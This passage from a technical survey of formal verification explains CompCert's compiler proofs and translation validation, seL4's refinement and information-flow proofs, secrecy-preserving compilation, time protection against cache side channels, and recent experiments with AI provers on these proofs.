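The rule about sharing turns register allocation into a graph-colouring problem. Each variable is a node, an edge joins two variables that must not share a register, and each node gets a different register from its neighbours. CompCert used a well-known colouring heuristic that is hard to prove correct, and Leroy wrote it as ordinary, unproved code. A small program then checked that the two ends of every edge had different registers, and that integers and floating-point numbers were in registers of the right kind. Leroy proved this checker correct in Coq. If the check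 failed, compilation stopped, so a bug in the colouring code could prevent a program from compiling but could not produce a wrong compiled program.

Checking each result in this way is called translation validation. If a validator accepts a pair (*S*, *C*) only when *C* preserves the meaning of *S*, then any compiler, however unreliable, becomes a verified compiler if it outputs only what the validator accepts. Without a proof that the validator is correct, the method increases confidence in the output but does not prove that it is correct. No validator can accept every correct translation, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. Since version 2.0, released in 2013, CompCert (2025) has used validation for all of register allocation. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, a 2025 paper on another verified compiler, mentions further uses in instruction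 scheduling and in the proof of seL4's machine code.

Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, measured how much work validation saves. He had an AI coding agent write two versions of each of three optimisations for a small compiler, one with a full proof and one that instead supplied a certificate with each result for a verified checker to examine. For the optimisation that removes unreachable code, the certificate version took the agent 18 minutes and 42 new lines, while the proved version took almost six hours, 549 lines of code and 4,348 lines of proof. Across the three optimisations, the proved versions took about 8 to 20 times as long. The advantage shrinks to roughly a factor of four when the work on the checker, which all certificates share, is included. Certificates also slow down each run of the compiler,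 since checking one took much longer than producing it.

A single compiler improvement can combine both methods. Framatome's generated C code contains long series of structure copies, and CompCert uses unproved code to expand these into assembly. Berard and Kreckel describe a change to Chamois-CompCert, a research version of the compiler. An unproved program selects adjacent copies to merge, and a verified checker compares the result with the original. A fully proved pass then expands the merged copies into ordinary loads and stores. The change makes the compiled code faster and removes an unproved component from the trusted computing base.

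Proof-carrying code compares the compiler's output with a fixed specification, such as never accessing memory out of bounds, instead of with the source program. The compiler delivers a proof that its output meets the specification, and the recipient checks that proof, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the compiler or the sender. In simple cases, such as Java bytecode, the proof is just a set of type annotations. The guarantee covers only what is in the specification, so code can compute the wrong answer and still pass a memory-safety check. Leroy notes that CompCert's theorem could in principle generate such proofs. Given a proof that *S* meets a specification, the theorem yields a proof that *C* does too, but each proof would contain the correctness proof of the entire compiler.

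### Effort, speed and scope

In 2009 CompCert consisted of 42,000 lines of Coq and had taken about three person-years to develop. The compiler made up 14 per cent of the lines, the semantics 10 per cent and the proofs 76 per cent, which is more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. On a small set of test programs, CompCert's compiled code was 7 per cent slower than GCC's at its first optimisation level and 12 per cent slower than at its second. It was more than twice as fast as GCC's code without optimisation, which mattered to an industry that often switched optimisations off because it did not trust them.

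CompCert now accepts almost all of C 2011 and generates code for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors. According to its manual, about 90 per cent of the compiler's algorithms are proved. On 64-bit ARM, its code is still about 10 per cent slower than code from GCC at its first optimisation level, and slower still on matrix calculations, because CompCert has no loop optimisations. Threads that share memory are also a gap, and in 2024 Blazy described correctness proofs for them based on the full C 2011 rules as an open question. According to CompCert's project news, the compiler was qualified in March 2026 for a flight computer in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, the first time that using a compiler had earned certification credit for critical avionics software.

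AI agents are quickly reducing the time such proofs take. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) guided an AI agent to a 7,800-line proof for one pass of another verified compiler in about 96 hours. A closely related pass had taken human experts several months. Wang and colleagues had AI agents translate CompCert's verified core, about 149,000 lines, from Coq to the proof assistant Lean in roughly six weeks. Before the agents began most of the proofs, a review found that 1,091 theorem statements had become simply "True". A proof assistant will accept a proof of "True", so somebody still has to check that the theorems are the intended ones.

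### Code that CompCert did not compile

People compile the files of a large program separately and then link them. Until version 2.7 in 2016, CompCert's theorem covered only programs compiled as a whole. It now also covers separately compiled files. If the C files would link into a valid C program, the assembly files also link, and the result preserves the meaning of that C program. The proof uses a method by Kang and colleagues, in which every pass must give the same result whether linking happens before or after it. Users can link CompCert's output with a library compiled by GCC, but the theorem does not cover the combination because it requires CompCert to have compiled every file.

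In the register example, suppose line 2 is *b* = *f*(*a*), where *f* is a routine written by hand in assembly. Line 3 still uses *a*, so the value of *a* must survive the call. CompCert may keep it in a register that, by convention, every routine must restore before it returns. If *f* breaks the convention, line 3 multiplies the wrong number, even though CompCert translated the file containing these lines correctly. A proof about one file must therefore assume that outside code follows such conventions and leaves the caller's private memory alone.

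Chaining the passes also becomes harder. Song, Cho and colleagues explain in *CompCertM* (2020) that CompCert's passes use three relations between source and target memory. The strictest requires identical memories, and the loosest lets blocks move or disappear. For a whole program, a proof with a stricter relation can replace a proof with a looser one. For a single file, a proof with a stricter relation guarantees more about the file but also requires stronger assumptions about the code around it, so neither proof implies the other.

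Two earlier extensions of CompCert dealt with this by making opposite trade-offs between generality and proof length. CompCertX does not allow files to call each other mutually, and it requires a proof that each file meets a well-behaved specification. Its proofs of the passes are only 16 per cent longer than CompCert's. Compositional CompCert lifts these restrictions but requires every pass to use the same complicated memory relation, and its proofs are 146 per cent longer than CompCert's. It also gives each call to an assembly routine its own copy of the registers, so its model does not capture the damage a routine does on a real processor when it fails to restore a register.

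CompCertM instead treats a broken convention as undefined behaviour. As with C code, the guarantee then holds if the assembly routines never trigger undefined behaviour, and someone has to prove that they don't. To chain passes with different memory relations, Song and colleagues compare a file with its translation only inside surrounding programs that respect all the relations in use. Their proofs of the passes are 19 per cent longer than CompCert's. They used the method on C and assembly routines that call each other, and on a hand-written conversion from integers to floating-point numbers that CompCert had assumed correct.

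*Fully Composable and Adequate Verified Compilation with Direct Refinements between Open Modules* (2023) replaces the several relations with one that all passes can share and that tracks the memory outside code must not touch. The result relates each source file to its assembly code without reference to the languages in between. Other source languages can also use CompCert's passes. *RustCompCert* (2026) describes a verified translation from a subset of Rust to Clight, which those passes then compile to assembly. The subset has no concurrency. The project is still under way and also aims to cover programs that combine safe Rust with C.

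## seL4: from an abstract specification to machine code

CompCert's theorem covers any C program without undefined behaviour, whatever the program is meant to do. The seL4 proof covers a single program. It starts one layer higher, with a specification of what that program should do, and extends down to the machine code that the processor executes.

### What the kernel does

seL4 shares the processor among threads, keeps programs in separate areas of memory, passes messages between them and notifies them of interrupts. It does very little else. File systems, networking and even device drivers run as ordinary programs outside the kernel, and Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes".

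A program's capabilities determine what it may do. A capability refers to an object, such as a thread or a page of memory, and carries certain rights to it. Programs can use capabilities and pass them on, but they can't forge them. A program makes requests to the kernel through six system calls. Five require a capability, and the sixth gives up the processor.

Capabilities also control free memory. At startup the kernel gives all of it to the first program. To create a thread, a program must supply some of its own free memory. The kernel turns that memory into a thread object, a step called retyping, and returns a capability to the new object. Since the kernel never takes memory for itself after startup, it can't run out, and one program can't deprive another of memory by making the kernel use it up. The kernel also records capabilities in a capability derivation tree, where each capability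 sits below the one it was made from.

### Four layers

The abstract specification describes what every system call does but not how the kernel does it. It includes the exact binary format of arguments and error reports, because user programs depend on these. Internally, it uses sets, lists, trees and functions. Where several results would be acceptable, it allows all of them.

The executable specification describes how the kernel works. The developers first wrote it in the functional language Haskell. They connected this program to a hardware simulator and ran ordinary user programs on it to try out the design early. A tool then translated the Haskell into Isabelle/HOL. The proof doesn't depend on the translation being correct, because the theorems are about the resulting Isabelle/HOL definitions rather than the Haskell program.

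The developers then rewrote the kernel by hand in C, because compiling the Haskell would have brought in a run-time system much larger than the kernel and because they wanted to tune the code for speed. Their semantics for C treats memory as a function from addresses to bytes and builds types and structures on top of that. It covers most of the language, but the kernel's programmers had to give up some habits, such as taking the address of a local variable.

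The bottom layer is the machine code. Two parts of the kernel look like this at each level:

| Layer | Record of where capabilities came from | Choice of the next thread |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | A tree | Any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread |
| Executable specification | A doubly linked list with some information about levels | A search through queues, highest priority first |
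| C code | The same list, with each capability packed into bit fields | The same search, with arrays and pointers |
| Machine code | Words at numbered addresses | Instructions that load, compare and jump |

### The theorems and how they chain

Each layer becomes a state machine that responds to events such as system calls and interrupts. The proof uses a definition of refinement that Daum, Billing and Klein set out in *Concerned with the Unprivileged*. Let run(*X*, σ, *s*) be the set of observable states in which machine *X* can end if it starts from the observable state σ and receives the finite sequence of events *s*. Then *X* refines *Y* if, for every σ and every *s*,

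run(*X*, σ, *s*) ⊆ run(*Y*, σ, *s*).

The proof is a simulation that matches every step of the lower layer with a step of the higher one. Because this definition compares states instead of requests and answers, related states must also look the same from outside, a condition the page allocator didn't need.

In 2009, Heiser and his colleagues proved that seL4's executable specification refines its abstract specification and that its C code refines the executable specification, so the C code refines the abstract specification. A later project showed that the machine code refines the C code, so the machine code also refines the abstract specification.

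New code can be added to seL4's chain of proofs through a specification of its own. One example is the optional "fastpath", a hand-optimised piece of C for the most common kind of message. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe writing a separate executable specification for it. They proved that the fast C code refines this specification, and that the specification refines the ordinary executable one. The two specifications are equally detailed, but the fast one performs its checks and updates in a different order, and much of the proof therefore shows that the order makes no difference. The two main functions have 287 lines of C, and their proof has 5,913 lines and took one experienced engineer about five months.

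The developers also proved that every system call finishes and that the kernel never crashes, provided the assumptions hold. The C code has exactly the bugs that the specification has, as Heiser and his colleagues admit, but the specification is about a third as long and far easier to reason about. Klein and colleagues proved security properties of the specification and used refinement to extend them to the C code. They estimate that this took at most a tenth of the effort of proving the same properties of the code directly.

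### Programs that may do anything

The kernel's behaviour depends on the programs that run on it, which nobody can know in advance, so the 2009 proof makes almost no assumptions about them. Whenever a user program runs, the model lets it change the processor's registers and all the memory open to user programs in any way, which covers anything a real program might do, even one written by an attacker. Unlike CompCert's guarantee, which lapses if the source program goes wrong, seL4's has no such condition on user programs. A malformed system call, for instance, can't make the kernel violate its specification.

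This model deliberately allows user programs to do more than they really can. It treats them all as one, so a running program can overwrite the memory of any other. This makes a proof about the kernel stronger, because it covers more user behavior. But nobody could use the model to prove that the kernel keeps programs apart.

Daum and colleagues later restricted each program to its own virtual memory, the addresses that the kernel's page tables make available to it. This broke the original proof, which had relied on the kernel's records of which memory belonged to users. They repaired it by proving that the page tables never give a program access to memory that does not belong to users. They also made the behaviour of user programs a parameter, and the theorem holds for every choice of it. Someone building a system on seL4 can therefore insert an exact model of a trusted program and leave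 the behaviour of untrusted programs arbitrary.

### Why one local check makes deletion safe

The developers proved more than 150 invariants. One of the simple ones is that kernel objects don't overlap in memory. A more important one is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. Most operations preserve it easily, and Isabelle can often prove this automatically. The two hard cases are deleting an object and retyping its memory, and they are the main reason the proof needs so many other invariants.

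When a thread waits for a message, the message channel keeps a pointer to the thread's record. If the kernel reused the record's memory for a page table, it would later follow that pointer and read page-table entries as if they described a thread. To prevent this, before reusing a region of memory, the kernel checks whether the region's capability has any children in the derivation tree. This takes a simple pointer comparison, whereas searching the whole system for leftover pointers would be slow.

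Heiser and his colleagues give a simplified version of the argument that this check is enough. They use four invariants and call an object live if it contains references to other objects.

1. If an object is live, a capability to it exists somewhere.
2. If a capability for free memory covers part of the region of another capability, it is a descendant of that other capability.
3. If a capability points to an object inside a region, it is a descendant of the capability for that region.
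4. If object *x* refers to object *y*, then *y* contains a reference that leads back to *x*, directly or through other objects.

Suppose the capability for a region has no children, and so no descendants. By invariant 2, nobody holds a separate capability to part of the region as free memory. By invariant 3, no capability points to an object inside it. Any objects there can't be live, because by invariant 1 a live object would have a capability.

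Pointers could still come from elsewhere, such as the message channel. If the channel still pointed to the thread's record, then by invariant 4 the record would contain a reference leading back to the channel and would therefore be live, which we have just ruled out. So nothing in the system points into the region, and the kernel can reuse it.

The proof must also show that every kernel operation, including deletion, preserves these four invariants. If a new operation created a capability without entering it in the derivation tree, the check could pass while the capability still pointed into the region. Because the developers reasoned about the whole system once, in the proof, the kernel doesn't have to search it for such capabilities at run time.

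### Checking the machine code against the C code

In 2009 the developers still had to trust GCC. CompCert seemed the obvious replacement and could compile seL4 with only minor changes, but the first kernel it produced crashed because seL4's linker scripts relied on GCC behavior that the C standard doesn't guarantee. This was easy to fix and wasn't CompCert's fault. According to Klein and colleagues, the deeper problem was that seL4 deliberately breaks some rules of C, for example when it turns integers into pointers to page tables. As they understood CompCert's semantics, its theorem doesn't cover such code. The two projects also use different semantics for C and proof assistants with different logics.

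Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, kept GCC as the compiler and checked its output. In an example from the paper, the C function `avg` takes two unsigned integers and returns `(i + j) / 2`. For an ARM processor, GCC compiles it to three instructions that add register 1 to register 0, shift register 0 right by one bit, and return.

The first step is to work out what the machine code computes. A tool called a decompiler reads the instructions and produces a mathematical function, here

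avg(*r*₀, *r*₁) = (*r*₁ + *r*₀) >>> 1,

where >>> shifts the bits to the right. It also proves that the instructions compute this function, according to a detailed model of the ARM instruction set that researchers at Cambridge have tested extensively against real processors.

Next, the tools translate the C function and the decompiled function into a common language of simple flow charts, and they compare the results with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. The convention for calling functions on ARM puts `i` in register 0 and `j` in register 1. So the question for the solver is whether there are values with *i* = *r*₀ and *j* = *r*₁ for which the two functions give different results. There are none, and that proves the refinement for this function. (If `i` and `j` are both 2³¹, the sum overflows and both versions return 0. The check establishes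 that the two layers agree, which is all that refinement asks.)

Three complications arise in larger functions:

- When a function calls another, the solver assumes that the C and machine versions of the called function return matching results for matching arguments. A separate check establishes this for each function.
- A loop may run any number of times. The tool looks for one point in the machine-code loop and one in the C loop, and proves by induction that each visit to the machine-code point has a matching visit to the C point.
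- The compiler may rely on promises that C programmers make, such as never using a null pointer. Here the earlier proof helps, because it has already shown that the kernel keeps those promises.

With GCC's first optimisation level, the check succeeded for 234 of 260 functions, including every function the original proof covered. The other 26 are 21 functions that operate the hardware directly, three startup functions with nested loops and two fastpath functions. The second level, which seL4 normally uses, makes the kernel 15 to 20 per cent faster but rearranges the code more heavily. By 2014, Klein and colleagues had successfully checked 214 of 266 functions at that level.

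This removes the compiler and linker from the trusted computing base and, more surprisingly, the semantics of C. Even if the developers misread the C standard, everything they proved about the C program holds for the machine code, as long as the machine code refines the program as they understood it. People have to trust the two ends of a chain of refinements, but a mistake in a middle layer can only make a proof fail. In place of the compiler, they have to trust the model of the processor and the checking tools, which include the solvers and an unverified translation into flow charts.

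### What the proof cost

The 2009 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and took 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof had 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years. Nine of those person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, and the other 11 went into the seL4 proof itself.

Of those 11 person-years, the step from the abstract to the executable specification took eight, and the step to C took less than three. Proving invariants took about 80 per cent of the effort in the first step. The refinement argument itself, which matches the two layers, took at most 20 per cent. The step to C took less effort because the developers could reuse the invariants from the first step and had to prove hardly any on the C code.

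Student projects and the port to x86 processors had turned up 16 bugs, and the work on the C code then uncovered 144. None was a deep flaw in an algorithm, since the first step had already dealt with those. Many were simple slips, but they could often crash the kernel or open a security hole. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF if no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code compared the result with 0.

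Some changes to a verified kernel require much more proof work than others. The developers took a day to design and write a system call that bundles several existing ones, and adjusting the proof took less than a week. Adding a single-use capability for replying to messages changed less than 5 per cent of the code, but the proof took about a person-year because the old invariants relied on the kernel creating and deleting capabilities only under tight restrictions, and it creates and deletes the new ones during ordinary messaging.

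The seL4 proofs now run to well over a million lines. Cock and colleagues suspected that the work on invariants made the verification effort grow with the square of the kernel's size. Heiser now states as a general rule that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Splitting a specification of size *n* into *k* independent modules would then reduce the effort from *n*² to *k*(*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*. Heiser considers this very optimistic, because the modules together would almost certainly need a longer specification. Splitting is also of little use for seL4, whose parts depend on each other too closely to separate.

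### AI provers on the seL4 proofs

Two groups tested AI on these proofs in 2026. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that builds a proof one step at a time. A language model trained on existing seL4 proofs suggests possible next steps, Isabelle tries them, and the search continues from the most promising results. Other tools discard goals that have a counterexample. If the search gets stuck, Sledgehammer, Isabelle's strongest general-purpose automatic prover, tries to finish the proof. The system proved 77.6 per cent of the theorems in three test sets, compared with 40.3 per cent for Sledgehammer alone.

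Most of these successes are short proofs. When the human proof is longer than ten lines, the system succeeds about 20 per cent of the time. Overall, the theorems it proved account for only 36.2 per cent of the lines in the human proofs. That share is probably a better guide to how much proof-writing work the system would save an expert than the figure of about 80 per cent that He and colleagues estimate, because their figure gives a one-line proof the same weight as a fifty-line proof.

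Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model to write the whole proof at once, with an explanation of each step. It proved 51.67 per cent of 660 seL4 theorems. The test theorems differ from those of He and colleagues, and this model also received the relevant definitions and lemmas with each theorem, so the two systems' percentages aren't directly comparable.

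Both benchmarks measure how well a system can prove a statement that somebody has already formulated and proved, not how well it can find an invariant, write a specification or notice that the kernel's design has to change. Those tasks took up much of the original project. When the developers added the reply capabilities, for example, some of the conditions they set out to prove turned out to be false. The 77.6 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the 11 person-years of work AI could have done. The results probably still understate what AI can now do on seL4. Both groups used small models with about 7 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best current ones, and AI agents wrote far longer proofs about compilers in the same year.

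### What the proofs cover now

The proofs apply to particular versions of the kernel. According to the seL4 Foundation, the proofs reach the machine code on 32-bit ARM and 64-bit RISC-V processors if GCC uses moderate optimisation. On 64-bit Arm they stop at the C code, so users of that version still have to trust the compiler. In *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story*, Spinale (2025) reported that the checking tool had to catch up with changes in both seL4 and GCC. He was rewriting it and had yet to add support for 64-bit Arm and the second optimisation level.

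The C-level proofs have advanced faster. In March 2026 Heiser still listed two important gaps, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* has since reported progress on both. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, has completed the proof that the 64-bit Arm kernel enforces confidentiality, meaning that programs can't learn information without permission. It has also proved that the C code of the mixed-criticality version meets its specification on RISC-V. This version can guarantee processor time to urgent tasks while less important ones run, a feature carmakers need. Proofcraft will now adapt the proof to 64-bit Arm.

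All these results rest on assumptions:

- **A single processor core.** The proof treats the kernel as one sequence of steps, with interrupts only at a few chosen points. On several cores, other code could change shared data in the middle of an operation. Work on a multicore version is in progress.
- **Hand-written assembly code.** This includes the code that saves and restores a program's registers when it enters and leaves the kernel.
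- **Caches and address translation.** Processors keep copies of recent page-table entries, and the kernel has to discard these copies when it changes the tables. The model doesn't include them, so the proof wouldn't reveal a missing instruction to discard them.
- **Startup code.** The theorems begin once the kernel is running, and so assume that it started in a proper state. A 2026 audit of code outside the proofs led to several security fixes.
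- **Timing.** The confidentiality proof doesn't cover what a program can learn by measuring how long things take.
- **Hardware that matches its model.** In the model, an interrupt that the kernel has switched off never arrives. On one development board, Klein and colleagues often saw such interrupts arrive anyway.

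## Secrecy and timing: what refinement can lose

An implementation can refine a specification that keeps a secret and still give the secret away. Suppose a system receives a secret bit and then outputs one bit in public, and the specification allows either output whatever the secret is. If we write each behaviour as a pair (secret, output), the specification allows all four pairs:

*B*(*A*) = {(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1)}.

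Someone who sees the output can't rule out either value of the secret. Now take an implementation that always outputs the secret itself:

*B*(*C*) = {(0, 0), (1, 1)}.

This is a subset of *B*(*A*), so the implementation refines the specification. Yet anyone who sees the output knows the secret, a problem called the refinement paradox.

The page allocator has the same weakness. If pages 1 and 2 are free, its specification allows it to return either one. Code that returns page 1 when a secret bit is 0 and page 2 when it is 1 therefore passes the refinement proof. The specification left the choice open for the programmer's convenience and does not prevent the choice from depending on a secret.

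### Properties that compare runs

Every run of the leaky system satisfies the specification, which allows both (0, 0) and (1, 1). We can detect the leak only by comparing runs and noticing that (0, 1) and (1, 0) never occur.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of such cases. An ordinary guarantee requires only that *B*(*X*) ⊆ *G*, so it passes down to every refinement of *X*. A hyperproperty is a set *H* of permitted sets of behaviours, and a system *X* meets it if *B*(*X*) ∈ *H*. A refinement of *X* may not meet *H*, because removing behaviours from a set in *H* can produce a set that is not in *H*.

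Refinement can lose a guarantee about average response time as well as secrecy. Suppose the average over all runs must stay below one second, and a specification allows one run that takes 0.2 seconds and another that takes 1.5. The average is 0.85 seconds, which meets the requirement. An implementation that has only the slow run refines this specification but exceeds the limit.

Refinement does preserve a hyperproperty *H* if *H* is subset-closed, meaning that whenever a set of behaviours belongs to *H*, all its subsets do too. A requirement that no two runs differ in a certain way is subset-closed, because removing runs can't create a forbidden pair. A requirement that every run be matched by another run of a certain kind usually isn't, because the implementation may lack the second run. "Every output must be possible with every secret" failed above because it is a requirement of this second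 kind.

The standard definition of secrecy is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. The idea is that nothing secret has any effect on what the public sees. One common version requires that for any two runs *t*₁ and *t*₂ in *B*(*X*) that finish,

if *t*₁ and *t*₂ have the same public inputs, they have the same public outputs.

This version is subset-closed, so refinement preserves it. It avoids the paradox because the free specification already fails this version, since the runs (0, 0) and (0, 1) have the same public inputs and different outputs. But a system that tosses a fair coin and prints the result also fails, although it leaks nothing.

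Ordinary proof methods still work for such requirements. Clarkson and Schneider show that if two finite runs are always enough to expose a violation, one can put two copies of the system side by side and prove an ordinary property of the combined system. For noninterference, one proves that if both copies receive the same public inputs, they produce the same public outputs.

### Removing the freedom from seL4's specification

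In *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for seL4's C code. They divided the programs on the machine into partitions, and a policy listed which partitions may send information to which. They assumed that all user programs are malicious, work together and know the whole system's code.

Suppose partition 1 may send information to partition 2 but not the other way round. If two starting states of the kernel look the same to partition 1 and to the scheduler but differ in partition 2, the theorem implies that partition 1 still looks the same in both runs after any number of steps.

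As with refinement, the proof considers one step at a time. Write *s* ~ₚ *t* if partition *p* can't tell the states *s* and *t* apart. The condition to prove is that if

- *s* ~ₚ *t*,
- the scheduler's data are the same in *s* and *t*, and
- the running partition's data are the same too, in case it may send information to *p*,

then *s*′ ~ₚ *t*′ for every state *s*′ that can follow *s* and every state *t*′ that can follow *t*. A simulation proof needs only some matching step, but this condition covers every pair of next steps. An implementation that has fewer steps therefore satisfies it as well, which is how Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, prove that refinement preserves it.

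The condition also prevents the specification from leaving open any choice that a user program could observe. If *s* and *t* are the same state, all three assumptions hold, so any two states that can follow *s* must look the same to every partition.

seL4's abstract specification left several such choices open. In some places the kernel made a visible decision by consulting data that exist in the C code but not in the specification. The specification showed only that several results were possible, and each such place was a potential leak. The developers added the missing detail to the specification and then repaired the refinement proof. They also replaced the scheduler's free choice of thread with a fixed timetable for the partitions. Of the roughly 51 person-months that the project took, 23 went into making the specification more deterministic, 26 into the security proofs and two into the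 new scheduler.

The attempt to prove noninterference also revealed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, because the kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, a partition could find out whether another partition still held a capability to an object by deleting its own. To prevent this, the developers required the system's configuration to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses partitions, in a place no partition can reach, so that a partition never deletes the last one. They also had to require all interrupts except the timer's to stay off, so device drivers must keep checking their devices instead of waiting for a signal.

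When a kernel runs on several processor cores, comparing the states before and after a system call can miss a leak. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a kernel that counts attempts to send a message to each thread. The code adds 1 to the counter, checks whether the policy permits the message, and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. After a forbidden attempt the counter is back where it started, but the receiver may be running on another core and see it change. A refinement proof that treats the whole call as one step misses this temporary change. Sun and colleagues require that whenever an implementation step changes what a thread can see, a matching specification step does so too, and that the policy treats both steps alike. They applied the method to the multicore version of ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems.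 They found two leaks in the standard, both already known from its single-core version, and proved a corrected design secure.

### Compilers that preserve secrecy

Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, notes that the usual notion of compiler correctness does not preserve security properties. A theorem like CompCert's preserves noninterference for the inputs and outputs it counts as observable, because *B*(*C*) ⊆ *B*(*S*) and noninterference is subset-closed. But that guarantee does not cover attackers who run code inside the same program or measure its running time.

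The first gap matters for a cryptographic library that is part of a web browser. Even if the library's source code never reveals its private key, a bug elsewhere in the browser may let an attacker read the key from memory. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018), in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*, compare criteria for compilers that would protect the library from any code around it. Their idea is to show that low-level attackers can achieve nothing that an attacker writing in the source language couldn't also achieve:

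| Properties preserved | For every low-level attacker there must be | May the compiler remove behaviours? |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of single runs | for each resulting behaviour, some source-level attacker that can cause it | Yes |
| Subset-closed hyperproperties | one source-level attacker that can cause all of the resulting behaviours | Yes |
| All hyperproperties | one source-level attacker that causes exactly the same set of behaviours | No |

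The difference between the first two rows explains why secrecy is harder to preserve. Suppose a low-level attacker reads a key and prints it. For any single run, some source-level attacker prints the same key, because it can contain a lucky guess. But if two runs use different keys, no fixed guess matches both. The last row is so strict that a compiler may not even replace a scheduler that chooses freely with one that follows a fixed order.

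Researchers have proved such criteria for some compilers. *SECOMP* (2024) aims at a variant of the criterion in the first row, restricted to safety properties, for C programs divided into compartments. *Misquoted No More* (2026) proves a stronger criterion than the one in the last row, because it also covers comparisons between different programs. Its proof applies to programs that perform input and output and are written in the verification language F*.

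Timing needs a different remedy. Suppose a program must choose between *a* and *b* according to a secret bit. An `if` statement might take longer for one choice than for the other, so careful programmers write

`(mask & a) | (~mask & b)`

where `mask` is all 1s or all 0s depending on the secret. The processor then executes the same instructions either way. A compiler may recognise the pattern and turn it back into a branch. The result is the same and the translation is a correct refinement, but the program now leaks. *Breaking Bad* (2024) reports that compilers introduce such leaks widely in cryptographic libraries, on every processor architecture and at every optimisation level tested.

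A compiler proof can rule this out if the semantics also records every branch condition and every memory address accessed, as the usual model does. A program is "constant-time" if this record doesn't depend on secrets, which is noninterference with the record counted as observable behaviour. A direct proof that a compiler preserves this property has to compare four runs, two of the source program and two of the compiled one. Researchers have nonetheless completed such proofs for the Jasmin compiler and, according to *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025), for most phases of CompCert. Even a constant-time program can leak secrets to Spectre attacks, which exploit the way modern processors execute instructions speculatively, before determining whether the program should run them.

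### Time protection

An instruction set defines what each instruction computes but not how long it takes. So even when a processor correctly implements its instruction set and a kernel correctly implements its specification, timing can still leak one program's secrets to another.

Caches are the best-known example. They keep recently used data close to the processor so that the next access is faster. Suppose a spy program fills the cache with its own data. When another program runs, its data replace some of the spy's, and the addresses it uses determine which. The spy then times its own memory accesses, and the slow ones reveal roughly which addresses the other program used. If those addresses depend on a key, the spy learns something about the key. The two programs share no memory, so a proof that covers only memory access does not rule out this leak.

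Qian Ge and colleagues proposed a defence called time protection and built it for seL4. The kernel has two ways to deal with each piece of hardware state that affects timing:

- **Partition it.** Large caches outside the processor core choose a place for data by its physical address. The kernel can therefore give each program memory that maps to its own part of the cache.
- **Flush it.** The small caches and prediction tables inside the core can't be divided this way, so the kernel resets them to a fixed state whenever it switches programs. Flushing may take longer if the previous program changed a lot of data, which would itself be a signal. The kernel therefore pads the switch by waiting until a fixed time, late enough for the slowest possible switch.

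This works only if the hardware supports it. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* lists the features Ge found missing. The x86 and Arm processors that Ge tested had no instruction to flush many of the structures inside the core, and some of those structures couldn't be switched off either. On x86, the kernel couldn't flush the smallest cache without flushing all the larger ones, which is very slow. None of the processors offered a way to wait until an exact time, although padding in software worked fairly well in measurements.

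Software can replace some missing instructions. If there is no instruction to flush a cache, for example, the kernel can load enough of its own data to push everything else out. But proving that this works requires an exact model of which data the cache discards, and manufacturers are unlikely to publish one. With a flush instruction, the proof needs only the manufacturer's promise that the instruction resets the cache. Sison and his colleagues therefore want a new contract between hardware and software that adds such promises to the instruction set without specifying how long each instruction takes.

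Cheshire, a RISC-V platform they use with ETH Zürich, shows that such hardware is possible. Its `fence.t` instruction flushes all state inside the core and then waits until a preset time. Its last-level cache can be split into parts of different sizes, and the kernel can flush each part separately. This helps when one partition may send data to another through shared memory but must receive nothing back. Even the receiver's reads change what is in the cache, which the sender could detect, so the kernel has to flush the shared part.

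The group published a formal definition of time protection in 2023, but the proof that seL4 enforces it is unfinished. According to Sison's slides from July 2026, the proof for the abstract specification was still in progress. It depends on an invariant that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses, because any other memory the kernel touched could leave a trace in the cache. The group was also extending the refinement proof to show that the C code stays within that set. These proofs cover complete isolation, and one-way communication will need further proofs.

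### Robustness and fairness

Some properties people want from neural networks also involve comparing runs. Robustness, in one sense, requires that similar inputs get the same answer. One kind of fairness requires that two loan applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision, which is noninterference with sex as the secret.

A new version of a network keeps both properties if it gives the same output as the old one for every input. But engineers often accept small differences, for instance when they convert a network to 8-bit integers. Suppose the specification allows any score within 0.001 of the exact one, and the bank grants a loan if the score is at least 0.5. The exact network gives a man and a woman with otherwise identical applications the same score, 0.5. The converted network gives him 0.5004 and her 0.4996. Both scores are within the tolerance, so each run meets the specification,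 but only he gets the loan.

Engineers can prove fairness or robustness again for the converted network by analyzing two copies of it side by side. Alternatively, they can prove the property for the exact network with a margin that covers the conversion error. If two exact scores differ by at most *d*, and conversion changes each by at most *e*, then the converted scores differ by at most *d* + 2*e*. The decisions are guaranteed to stay the same only if both exact scores are more than *e* away from the threshold.

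## Hardware verification and complete verified stacks

The seL4 proofs end at a model of the processor's instruction set, and Heiser points out that nothing guarantees that processors match it. Closing this gap requires a proof that the circuit refines the instruction set, which then serves as both the bottom layer for the software and the specification for the hardware.

### The instruction set as a contract

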